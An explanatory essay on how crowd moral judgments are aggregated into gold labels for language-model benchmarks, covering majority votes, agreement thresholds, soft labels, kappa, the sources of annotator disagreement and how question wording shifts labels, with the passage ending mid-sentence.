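# Aggregating Crowd Moral Judgments into Ground-Truth Labels

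## From a moral scenario to a gold label

A moral judgment dataset is a collection of short descriptions of behaviour, each labelled with a verdict. For example, talking loudly through a film in a crowded cinema might be labelled "wrong", and bringing a passport on a flight "not wrong". AI researchers use these datasets to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a test, the model produces a verdict for each description, and a program counts how often these verdicts match the labels.

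Usually several people judged each scenario, some of them disagreed, and the dataset's makers chose a rule for turning the answers into a single label that looks like a fact about the scenario. The rule hardly matters when everyone agrees, but when people disagree, it determines which answer counts as correct and sometimes whether the scenario stays in the dataset.

### Why researchers collect moral judgments

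*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, gives two reasons to test the moral competence of language models. First, people already ask chatbots what they ought to do, for example about a relative's end-of-life care or a problem at work, and bad advice can do harm. Second, developers are building agents that act in a person's place, and these agents will face ethical questions their designers did not foresee, unless the designers confine them to a setting where every conflict has already been settled. Snoswell and colleagues found 2 papers from 2020 that evaluated models' moral competence and 34 from 2024. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers or expert opinion.

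Matching a reference standard is a fairly modest achievement. Joshua May, a philosopher who wrote a paper on the subject with researchers from Google DeepMind, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that moral performance means producing acceptable answers, while moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that bear on the case. Comparing a model's answers with labels tests only performance. But performance is easy to check across thousands of scenarios, and nobody would want a model that failed even that test to make decisions such as organ allocation, which is May's example.

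### From scenario to answers

Construction starts with the scenarios. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a survey of 45 datasets, separate the scenario, which describes a situation, from the label, which records a judgment of it. The two can come from different places: a researcher can take a story from an internet forum and pay strangers to judge it. An item is one scenario, or a pair of scenarios, together with a question. Here is an invented one:

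> I had promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday evening I cancelled, because my brother was in town for one day and I wanted to see him. Was it morally wrong to cancel?

Choosing scenarios already takes judgment. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, drew 500 items from ETHICS, a large benchmark of everyday moral scenarios. They wanted short, clear items whose answer plausibly depended on something moral, such as harm or a breach of trust, and left out items that a reader could settle by a factual guess or by spotting a telltale word. The cancelled move would probably have met these criteria, since it sets a promise against a family tie and needs no special knowledge.

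Next the makers need annotators, the people who judge the items, or some substitute for them. Clausen and colleagues sort the sources into four groups. Laypeople, many of them paid crowd workers, judge items on request, though crowd workers are often young, liberal and North American. Forum votes are cheap and plentiful, and come mostly from a section of Reddit where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong; young North American men are probably overrepresented there. Experts offer more control over the scenarios, often through established psychology questionnaires. Language models now write synthetic scenarios and sometimes the verdicts as well, which is circular if the point is to compare models with people. Most datasets mix these sources, and most descend from just three older collections, so a skew in one of those recurs in datasets that look new.

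The number of annotators varies but is usually small. Machidon and colleagues gave each item to three people from a pool of five. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) had five crowd workers compare each pair of actions for one part of the dataset. Some dataset makers also screen people first. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) required crowd workers to pass a qualification test before writing scenarios for ETHICS, the dataset introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Dataset makers who rely on forums can't screen people this way or set the number of judgments, which depends on how many users chose to comment.

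The annotators then get instructions and a question, such as whether an act was wrong, which of two acts was worse, or who was to blame in a quarrel. Machidon and colleagues told their annotators to judge the scenario as written, assume ordinary circumstances, add no hypothetical facts, and set law and etiquette aside unless directly relevant. An annotator who followed these instructions could not excuse the cancelled move by supposing that the friend had plenty of other helpers.

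Ideally, annotators answer independently. This is harder to ensure with forum votes because users can read one another's comments, which is partly why Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the original post. Suppose five people judge the cancelled move on their own. Three answer "wrong" because the friend had relied on the promise and had one evening left to find somebody else. Two answer "not wrong" because the brother would be gone by Sunday and a friend ought to understand.

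### One item, three labels

The aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several answers into a label, determines what the dataset records. Usually the aim is a gold label, the single answer that the dataset treats as correct. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, calls aggregation the most widely adopted way of dealing with disagreement. She accepts a single answer where people largely agree, as they do on whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to it on questions where people can reasonably differ.

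The same five answers can lead to three quite different outcomes:

| Rule | Result for the cancelled move |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gold label: "wrong" |
| Agreement threshold of four in five | No label; the item leaves the dataset |
| Soft label | 0.6 "wrong", 0.4 "not wrong" |

A majority vote records the winning label but not the margin. In the finished dataset, the cancelled move and a scenario on which all five annotators agreed are both labeled "wrong", so users can't tell that the annotators disagreed about the move. Partly for this reason, Plank urges dataset makers to publish the individual answers as well.

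An agreement threshold is the minimum share of matching answers that an item needs to stay in the dataset. The cancelled move has three matching answers out of five, or 60%, so a threshold of 80% removes it. The validation procedure in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) requires two thirds of annotators, rounded up, to pick the intended answer. Two thirds of five is 3.33, which rounds up to four, so a 3-to-2 item would fail there too. The procedure also rejects an item if half or more of the annotators flag it as unclear. An item is contested when competent annotators understand it and still disagree. A threshold on agreement alone cannot distinguish a contested item from a badly written one.

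A soft label keeps the split by recording the share of annotators who gave each answer. The Moral Dilemma Dataset in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does this for 22,451 forum posts and adds a consensus score, which runs from 0.5 for maximum disagreement to 1 for complete consensus. The cancelled move would score near the bottom of this scale. However, its 0.6 is the share among only five people, so it is a rough guide to what a whole population thinks.

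Real items divide similarly. Clausen and colleagues reprint a Scruples post by a smoker who walked down a flight of stairs to avoid a man in a wheelchair who apparently wanted to ask for a cigarette. Four forum users thought the smoker was in the wrong and seven thought the other man was. In the two-way version of the label, the smoker's conduct is "right". A soft label would be 0.64 "right" and 0.36 "wrong", and a threshold of four-in-five agreement would have dropped the case.

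The last step is to train or score a model. If a model answers "not wrong" about the cancelled move, it agrees with two of the five annotators but gets no credit under majority vote. Under the threshold, its answer isn't scored at all. With a soft label, the scorer can compare the probabilities the model gave to each answer with the annotators' split, and a model that put 0.6 on "wrong" would match exactly. In training, a majority label teaches the model that cancelling is simply wrong, while a soft label teaches it that people disagree.

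Many published results compare a model's answers with majority-vote labels. Machidon and colleagues tested several models this way and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all released in 2025, matched between 88.3% and 88.9% of their annotators' majority labels. Readers need to know how well the annotators agreed with one another to interpret these figures.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

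The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey from 2008, work through a small case about labelling lines of dialogue. Their numbers carry over directly to moral verdicts. Two annotators judge 100 scenarios:

| | A: "wrong" | A: "not wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
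| **B: "wrong"** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: "not wrong"** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 scenarios, so raw agreement is 0.7. Some of that is luck. Two people who answered at random, without reading anything, would still agree now and then. Chance-corrected agreement removes this part, and its best-known form is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

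The expected agreement is calculated from how often each annotator gives each answer. A answers "wrong" 30% of the time and B 40% of the time, so by chance both would answer "wrong" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the scenarios and "not wrong" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, for a total of 0.54. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Although the two annotators agreed on 70% of the scenarios, they achieved only about a third of the agreement available beyond chance.

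The correction matters most in lopsided datasets. If 95% of the verdicts in a collection are "not wrong", two annotators who answered at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of the items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). If the real annotators agree on 90%, they have done slightly worse than chance, and kappa is just below zero.

With more than two annotators, the usual method is to count the pairs who agree. Five people form ten pairs. In the cancelled move, the three who answered "wrong" make three agreeing pairs and the two who answered "not wrong" make one, so agreement on the item is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. (The soft label's 0.6 is instead the share of people on the larger side.) This is the lowest possible agreement with five annotators and two possible answers. A four-to-one vote gives 0.6 and a unanimous one gives 1. The observed agreement is the average over all items.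 Fleiss' kappa, the common version for larger groups, estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers.

Machidon and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.881 among their annotators and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755. Those numbers are respectable, but the raw agreement implies that the annotators split on about 18% of the items, or roughly 90 of the 500, even though the benchmark's makers had picked the scenarios for clarity. This is because three people choosing between two answers either all agree or split two to one, and in a two-to-one split only one of the three pairs agrees. On each split item, one annotator's change of mind could have reversed the majority label.

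Kappa measures whether annotators are consistent with one another, not whether they are right. Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as a precondition for correctness, because if annotators contradict one another, either some of them are mistaken or the categories do not suit the material. But agreement cannot guarantee correctness, because annotators may share a prejudice. Annotators from a society that took slavery for granted might have reached a high kappa on questions about it simply because they held the same view.

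### What people judge and what is right

It is easy to confuse predicting what people will judge with establishing what is right. Clausen and colleagues connect the first task with descriptive ethics, the study of how people make moral judgments, and the second with normative ethics, the study of what makes an act right or wrong. "Most of these annotators think it was wrong to cancel" is a descriptive claim that anyone can check by counting their answers, while "It was wrong to cancel" is a normative claim that could be false even if all five annotators believed it.

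Dataset makers differ in how openly they distinguish what people judge to be wrong from what is wrong. Lourie and colleagues present their work as descriptive, and Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a pragmatic point of comparison, "not … moral ground truth". The word "accuracy" blurs this distinction because it suggests that a model which departs from the majority has made a moral mistake. Clausen and colleagues recommend "agreement" instead. The vote on the cancelled move shows what three of five people thought, but whether it is also evidence that cancelling was wrong remains in dispute.

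## Why annotators disagree about moral cases

A dataset maker can't tell from the three-to-two vote on the cancelled move why the annotators split. Someone may have clicked the wrong button or been confused by the scenario, or all five may have understood the case and held different views about promises. A dataset maker who knew the cause could discard a mistaken click or rewrite a confusing scenario, but would have a reason to keep a real difference of opinion.

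### Six sources of disagreement

Carelessness is the simplest source of disagreement. An annotator who earns a few cents per item may hurry and click "not wrong" without reading. Such inattention is fairly common. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed people online about moral dilemmas for *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), 67 of 461 participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. Careful annotators can also misread a case. One who thinks the speaker cancelled weeks before the move, when it was actually the night before, will judge a milder case than the one on the page.

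Annotators sometimes disagree because the item is unclear. Suppose a scenario describes someone who cancels on helping a friend move, but doesn't say whether the friend had other helpers. One annotator may imagine the friend moving alone while another imagines he had plenty of help, and each then gives a sensible answer about a different case. The word "wrong" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the person who cancelled deserves blame, or only that a better person would have shown up. Two annotators who both think cancelling was a bit shabby but forgivable could therefore give opposite answers, which is one reason the wording of the question affects the label.

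The remaining two sources of disagreement are moral. People can share values but weigh them differently. For example, everyone may accept that promises and family both matter, yet some put the promise first. People can also hold different values. Suppose a man sells his late grandfather's war medals to pay for a holiday. An annotator who cares about loyalty to family and country may think this is wrong, while one who thinks only harm and unfairness can make an act wrong will see nothing wrong with it. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) connects such disagreements with moral foundations theory, which explains some of the conflict between liberals and conservatives by their differing intuitions about care, fairness, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

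These sources of disagreement can mix. For example, an annotator who values loyalty may be quicker to imagine that the friend had plenty of help. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, distinguishes random from systematic variation. Random slips tend to cancel out as more people answer, but a systematic difference, such as a stricter reading of "wrong", remains.

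### Noise or human label variation

On the older view, disagreement is noise. Each item has one true label, and annotators report it with some error. If they are right more often than not and err independently, the majority label becomes more reliable as the group grows. Reliability models refine this by giving less weight to annotators who seem to err often. A good argument for this view is that people also disagree about hard arithmetic problems, which have one answer, so a split vote on a moral case doesn't prove that both answers are acceptable.

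Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She accepts that errors also occur and calls telling them apart from real signal an open challenge. Her term covers ambiguous items, unsure annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers, which are quite different things when the labels are moral verdicts. Two annotators who give different verdicts can both be right if they imagined different facts. If they imagined the same facts and meant the same thing by "wrong", their verdicts contradict each other, and showing that both are acceptable requires an ethical argument.

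Plank builds on a 2019 experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Raters read two sentences and moved a slider to show how likely the second was if the first was true, a task unrelated to morality. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 ratings per pair and removed unreliable raters, which left 496 pairs with about 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if disagreement is noise, the ratings should form a single bell curve around the true answer. For each pair, they fitted one curve to part of the ratings, then a mixture that could use several curves, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

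Most pairs needed only one curve, so the noise model was adequate for them. But it was wrong for 20% of pairs, where the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. It took dozens of ratings per item to detect these second clusters.

### Asking the same person again

If annotators disagree because of random slips, they should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then to rate them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share of reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

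In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a single available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs across up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% on three controversial ones.

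Haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer than the others. Boerstler and colleagues found a better explanation by estimating how much weight each participant gave to each feature of a patient, such as years of life gained or years spent waiting:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here P(A) is the probability that the participant picks patient A, a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and w₁ is the participant's weight for it. When the right-hand side is near zero, the choice is close to a coin flip. On controversial pairs, participants' choices were indeed less stable when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Under this model, people who share every value can still choose differently if their weights differ.

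On one controversial pair, the choices split 53% to 47%, so two different participants would disagree about half the time. The stability figures imply that one participant asked twice would give different answers about 20% of the time. By this rough estimate, 40% of the disagreement on that pair came from people wavering and the rest from lasting differences between them.

Asking annotators the same question again can't show why their lasting differences exist. Someone who misreads a scenario may misread it the same way next week, and someone with a strict idea of "wrong" will probably keep it. A changed answer isn't always a mistake either, because people sometimes think a case over and revise their judgment for good reasons.

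### Adding the missing facts

If annotators disagree because they imagine different circumstances, they should agree more once those circumstances are specified. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) includes relevant data, collected while preparing a fairness test for language models. Three annotators judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students, and must either report it or stay silent. The annotators chose an action from the dilemma alone, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also marked which option was better for the person described, here the bullying friend, regardless of which was morally better overall.

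| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas on which the three split |
|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person described? | 0.92 | 6 |
| Which action, before reading the consequences? | 0.32 | 51 |
| Which action, after reading them? | 0.36 | 48 |

The split counts follow from the raw agreement between each pair of annotators. All the annotators saw that silence was better for the bully. Their agreement fell sharply only when they were asked what to do, which suggests that they had mostly read and understood the dilemmas.

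Reading the consequences barely increased agreement among annotators. That counts against missing facts as the main cause of disagreement, though only for the facts supplied. The annotators may still have differed over how bad the bullying was, or whether the friend would stop if confronted. They had also just given an answer and may have been reluctant to change it. And because the consequences sat in the same spreadsheet row, the "before" answers are reliable only if nobody read ahead.

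Extra detail can increase disagreement because it gives people more to interpret. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, then sentences, then paragraphs, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They call this result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

### Reading the annotators' reasons

An annotator's written reason can reveal a misreading that isn't apparent from the label alone. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tested this in *VariErr NLI* (2024) with 500 items about what one sentence implies about another. Four annotators labelled the items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

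Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Removing the ones they did not uphold raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a chance-corrected scale, but items still had an average of 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8. Errors and plausible variation often occurred in the same items, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that the annotators who chose it later rejected. These items came from a set already known to divide people, so the figures won't apply to an ordinary dataset.

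When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept the explanations that most other annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. I would be wary of this filter in a moral dataset because annotators who reject a minority's reason may be outvoting the minority again.

Annotators who agree on a verdict can still disagree about the reasons for it. Machidon and colleagues asked annotators who judged an act wrong to tick the principles it violated, from a list of ten that included harm, promise-keeping and respect. They measured overlap as the number of principles two people both ticked, divided by the number that either ticked. Overlap averaged 0.42 on everyday scenarios and 0.27 on items about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, although the annotators agreed on 88% of verdicts across the whole dataset. Two people can call the cancelled move wrong, one because it broke a promise and the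 other because it showed disrespect, and they may disagree about the next case.

However, a stated reason may not be the real one, because people can answer by gut feeling and find a justification afterwards. An annotator can also withdraw a reason because a colleague's explanation changed their mind, not because they noticed a mistake.

### How much the text explains

Another approach is to look for features of a text that make people disagree about it. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, did this for three datasets with three to five annotators per item. The annotators had named the moral concerns or values in a text, such as fairness or loyalty, rather than judging whether anyone acted wrongly. Falk and Lapesa tried to predict disagreement from features such as length, emotion and irony. They measured it by entropy, which is zero when everyone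 gives the same answer and highest when the answers divide evenly.

These features explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement for a collection of arguments, 10% for Reddit posts and 18% for tweets. Complexity mattered most, and annotators disagreed more about longer texts. In the Reddit posts and tweets, irony was associated with more disagreement and storytelling with less.

The datasets contain no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so Falk and Lapesa could not test whether the annotators' values account for the unexplained part. Some of it may instead come from chance, because entropy calculated from three to five answers is a rough measurement and no feature of the text can predict which annotators happened to be available.

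They also compared a language model trained on majority labels with the same model calibrated to the variation by training on soft labels. In each cell below, the majority-trained model comes first:

| Measure (higher is better) | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Match with majority labels (F1) | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
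| Match with the worst-represented fifth of annotators (F1) | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.55 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong labels and missed ones. Calibration made the model better at identifying which texts people disagree about, but slightly worse at matching the majority. It didn't reliably improve results for the annotators whom the majority label represents worst, and it made their results worse on Reddit posts. The calibrated model's confidence also remained too low on Reddit posts that people agreed about.

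Models can learn from a post's text where to expect disagreement, so not all disagreement comes from random slips. But a convoluted post can cause misreadings as well as legitimate differences of interpretation, and correlations between text and disagreement don't separate the two.

### Looking for the same people on the same side

An annotator's random mistakes will fall on both sides of a question, but an annotator who cares a lot about loyalty should lean the same way whenever loyalty is at stake. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a text classifier predicted individual answers better once it could learn each annotator's habits, as annotator-specific models do.

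In the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each participant's choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of two different participants agreed 73% of the time on average, and models of one participant on different days agreed 80% of the time. The 80% figure would probably be higher with more data per session, because even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule reached only 89%. People differ from one another in consistent ways, but their judgments also overlap a great deal.

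Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns across cultures in *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive online comments were. Each person rated 40 comments and filled in a questionnaire about moral values. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least 24 ratings, with three or more from each of eight regions. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who failed one or more of five attention checks, so carelessness should account for less of the disagreement than usual.

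Davani and colleagues then divided the agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the region around China. Ratios varied more among the groups they formed by similarity of moral values, from 0.75 to 1.46. The group with the lowest ratio endorsed the questionnaire's moral statements least.

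The ratios make the differences sound larger than they are. Agreement among the sub-Saharan Africans was 0.14, and their agreement with everyone else was 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People from the same region still disagreed a lot, partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately picked many divisive comments. Region and moral outlook clearly matter, but no one could use them to predict a particular person's answer with much confidence. Judging offensiveness also differs from judging wrongness, so the effect could be larger or smaller for moral verdicts.

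An annotator's consistent lean can have more than one cause. Someone who uses "wrong" for anything less than ideal will look strict on every item, even if their values are not unusual. Checking for a lean also requires many answers from each annotator, with a record of who gave them, so it can't be done with a dataset that publishes only final labels.

### How much is error when there are only three to five answers

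For a single item, three to five answers can seldom settle the matter. Compare two imaginary items. On one, everybody really agrees, but each annotator slips one time in ten. On the other, the population is evenly divided and nobody slips. Simple probability gives the chance of each vote:

| Vote | Everyone agrees, with slips | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 73% | 25% |
| 2–1 | 27% | 75% |
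| 5–0 | 59% | 6% |
| 4–1 | 33% | 31% |
| 3–2 | 8% | 63% |

A four-to-one vote is about equally likely whether people are evenly divided on an item or really agree but sometimes slip. With three annotators, a quarter of the evenly divided items would get unanimous votes. The share of evenly divided items also matters. If only one item in ten were evenly divided and the rest had real agreement, about three quarters of the two-to-one votes would come from slips. The three-to-two vote on the cancelled move suggests a real division, but it could also occur if all five annotators misread the scenario in one of two ways.

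Split rates across a whole dataset can help show how much disagreement comes from slips, meaning carelessness or misreading. Machidon and colleagues' annotators split on about 18% of items. A slip rate of 6% could produce all of those splits, and the verdicts alone can't rule that out. Shafiei and colleagues' annotators split on 51 of 100 dilemmas when choosing an action, and slips could explain all of those splits only at a rate of about 22%. But the same annotators split on only 6 dilemmas when asked who benefits, which implies a slip rate of about 2%. If they were equally careful when choosing an action, slips would account for roughly 6 of the 51 splits. That is probably a low estimate, since the question about benefit is easier.

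Slips and misreadings could explain nearly all the disagreement on clear-cut items, but they probably explain only a minority of it on real dilemmas. An annotator could pass tests for careful reading, consistent answers and coherent reasons and still be morally mistaken.

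## How question wording and answer options change the label

Annotators can pick only from the answers a form offers, and their responses depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the form for the cancelled move had included a third answer, "not ideal, but forgivable". Some of the three people who chose "wrong" would probably have picked it instead, and "wrong" would have lost its majority even though nobody's opinion of the case had changed. Dataset makers therefore partly determine the label when they write the question and choose the answer options.

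### Choosing whom a car should kill

The Moral Machine is a website, opened in June 2016, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Each dilemma showed two groups of one to five characters. One group would die if the car stayed on course and the other if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The characters differed in traits such as age, gender, fitness and social status, but visitors had no option to treat them all alike.

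Because the site varied these features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one mattered on its own. For age, the result was:

P(spare the young) − P(spare the old) = 0.49

Visitors always had to let one group die, and when choosing between young and old, they spared the young about 75% of the time. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Researchers have since used these answers to build voting rules for cars, which makes sense only if the answers show how people want cars to behave.

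In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK what self-driving cars should do, and split them at random into two groups. The first group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The second group could also choose to treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, so the extra option explains the gap, rather than an unusual set of participants.

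In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to how Bigman and Gray had worded the equality option. They argued that because the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not the third, the third was attractive whatever people thought of the policy. The same policy could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On four of the eight questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

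That is a large drop, but most of the result held. With the reworded option, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Some of the drop may also reflect who answered, because the first study used samples that roughly mirrored the two countries' populations, while the second used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

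Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a third kind of question. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint and no loaded wording. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although the same site's forced choices had shown a preference for high-status people. But slider users still clearly favoured the young, whereas about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted to treat children and elderly people equally.

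The sliders may have anchored visitors to the choices they had just made, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference calculated from those choices. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved, but someone who moves a slider slightly can still be anchored to where it started. All three methods support saving more lives over fewer, but whether people think a car should spare the young depends on how they are asked.

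### Why one comparison can't express equal treatment

Awad and colleagues pointed out that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If everyone had done so, the measured age preference would have been zero. But it would also have been zero if half the people had wanted to save the young and half the old, so researchers can't tell from forced choices whether people share a belief in equality or are evenly split.

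Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify a deeper problem. Some values concern a whole pattern of decisions, and a question about one case can't capture them. Imagine that a car will face two accidents, each involving one man and one woman, and that a participant wants men and women to bear the harm equally:

| | First accident: the man dies | First accident: the woman dies |
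|---|---|---|
| **Second accident: the man dies** | Two men die | One of each dies |
| **Second accident: the woman dies** | One of each dies | Two women die |

This participant cares about the outcome but can't say who should die in the first accident, because the answer depends on the second. If they average over the possibilities, the reasons on each side cancel exactly. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest values of this kind, however many answers a researcher collects.

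Most moral datasets cover ordinary acts by individuals, where the problem is smaller but still present. For example, a teacher might give one student an extra day for an essay. Whether that is unfair depends on what the teacher does for the other students. An annotator who sees only this case has to guess how the teacher treats the others, and the label will record that guess as a view about deadlines.

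### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

The word a dataset uses to ask for a moral verdict could affect the label, since someone can act wrongly without deserving much blame. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested four words on 740 people. Everyone read the same 15 short stories, including ones about keeping a lost wallet, consensual incest and diverting a runaway train. Each person saw only one of the four words and rated statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), with 5 as neutral.

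| Word | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 |

The largest difference between words was 0.36 points. Word choice made a significant difference in two groups of stories, those about victimless acts and those about disgusting acts, but the averages in both groups stayed on the same side of the midpoint. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words.

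The order of the stories mattered more. Participants who began with the mildest of the three train stories, in which someone flips a switch, rated the three 3.73 on average. Those who began with the harshest, in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge, rated them 4.90. The adverb "morally" lowered the average rating for the disgusting acts, which involved eating habits, from 4.09 to 3.37, presumably because people can find a habit revolting without thinking it immoral.

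Moral datasets label individual stories, but averages over groups of stories can hide reversals on individual ones. Among people who saw the mildest train story first and a question without "morally", pushing the man averaged 5.53 for "wrong" but 3.98 for "blameworthy". The average for cannibalism also crossed the scale's midpoint when "morally" was absent, in both story orders. These reversals are only a hint, because each average comes from fewer than 50 people and, with so many stories and conditions, a few crossings would occur by chance.

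Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people use seven different terms to judge three versions of a dilemma about doing a smaller wrong to prevent a larger one. The versions differed only in what they said about the law. Participants judged the act more harshly when asked whether someone should do it, or whether it was the best action, than when asked whether it was wrong or blameworthy. Information about the law also influenced whether people called the act impermissible more than it influenced their other verdicts, but this second result did not hold up in an analysis that grouped the answers by dilemma.

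The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal showed every participant all the terms, which encourages people to distinguish between them. Participants in O'Hara and colleagues' experiment didn't know that other words were in use, as is normal for annotators. The studies also differ over what counts as a small difference. A gap of 0.36 points hardly matters to a psychologist studying whether people condemn incest more than lying, but it can matter a great deal when ratings have to be turned into yes-or-no labels.

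### How a small shift flips a label

Suppose that people's ratings of how wrong an act is form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about what O'Hara and colleagues observed, and that anyone who rates it above the midpoint of 5 would answer "wrong" to a yes-or-no question. A harsher word in the question then raises every rating by 0.36 points.

| | Average rating with each word | Share answering "wrong" | Majority label |
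|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 6.82 → 7.18 | 77% → 81% | "wrong" → "wrong" |
| Borderline case | 4.82 → 5.18 | 47% → 53% | "not wrong" → "wrong" |

The shift is about the same size in both rows, but it reverses the label only in the second. A wording effect that would be negligible in a study of average ratings would therefore change many labels in a dataset of borderline cases.

With only five annotators, a harsher word has a weaker effect on any one item because the label depends more on who happens to answer. In the borderline case, the chance of a majority for "wrong" rises from about 45% to 55%. But the harsher word pushes every item toward "wrong", so its effect doesn't average out across items as luck does. Across a thousand such items, it would add about a hundred "wrong" labels, and a model trained on them would learn a slightly stricter morality that nobody had chosen.

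### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Dataset makers sometimes ask whether an act has some feature, such as breaking a promise, and derive the verdict from a rule instead of asking for it directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this method, though it looks more objective, yields different labels from asking for the verdict.

They wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three things. A dog, for example, broke the pet policy if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, Balagopalan and colleagues collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people judge each one in each of two conditions:

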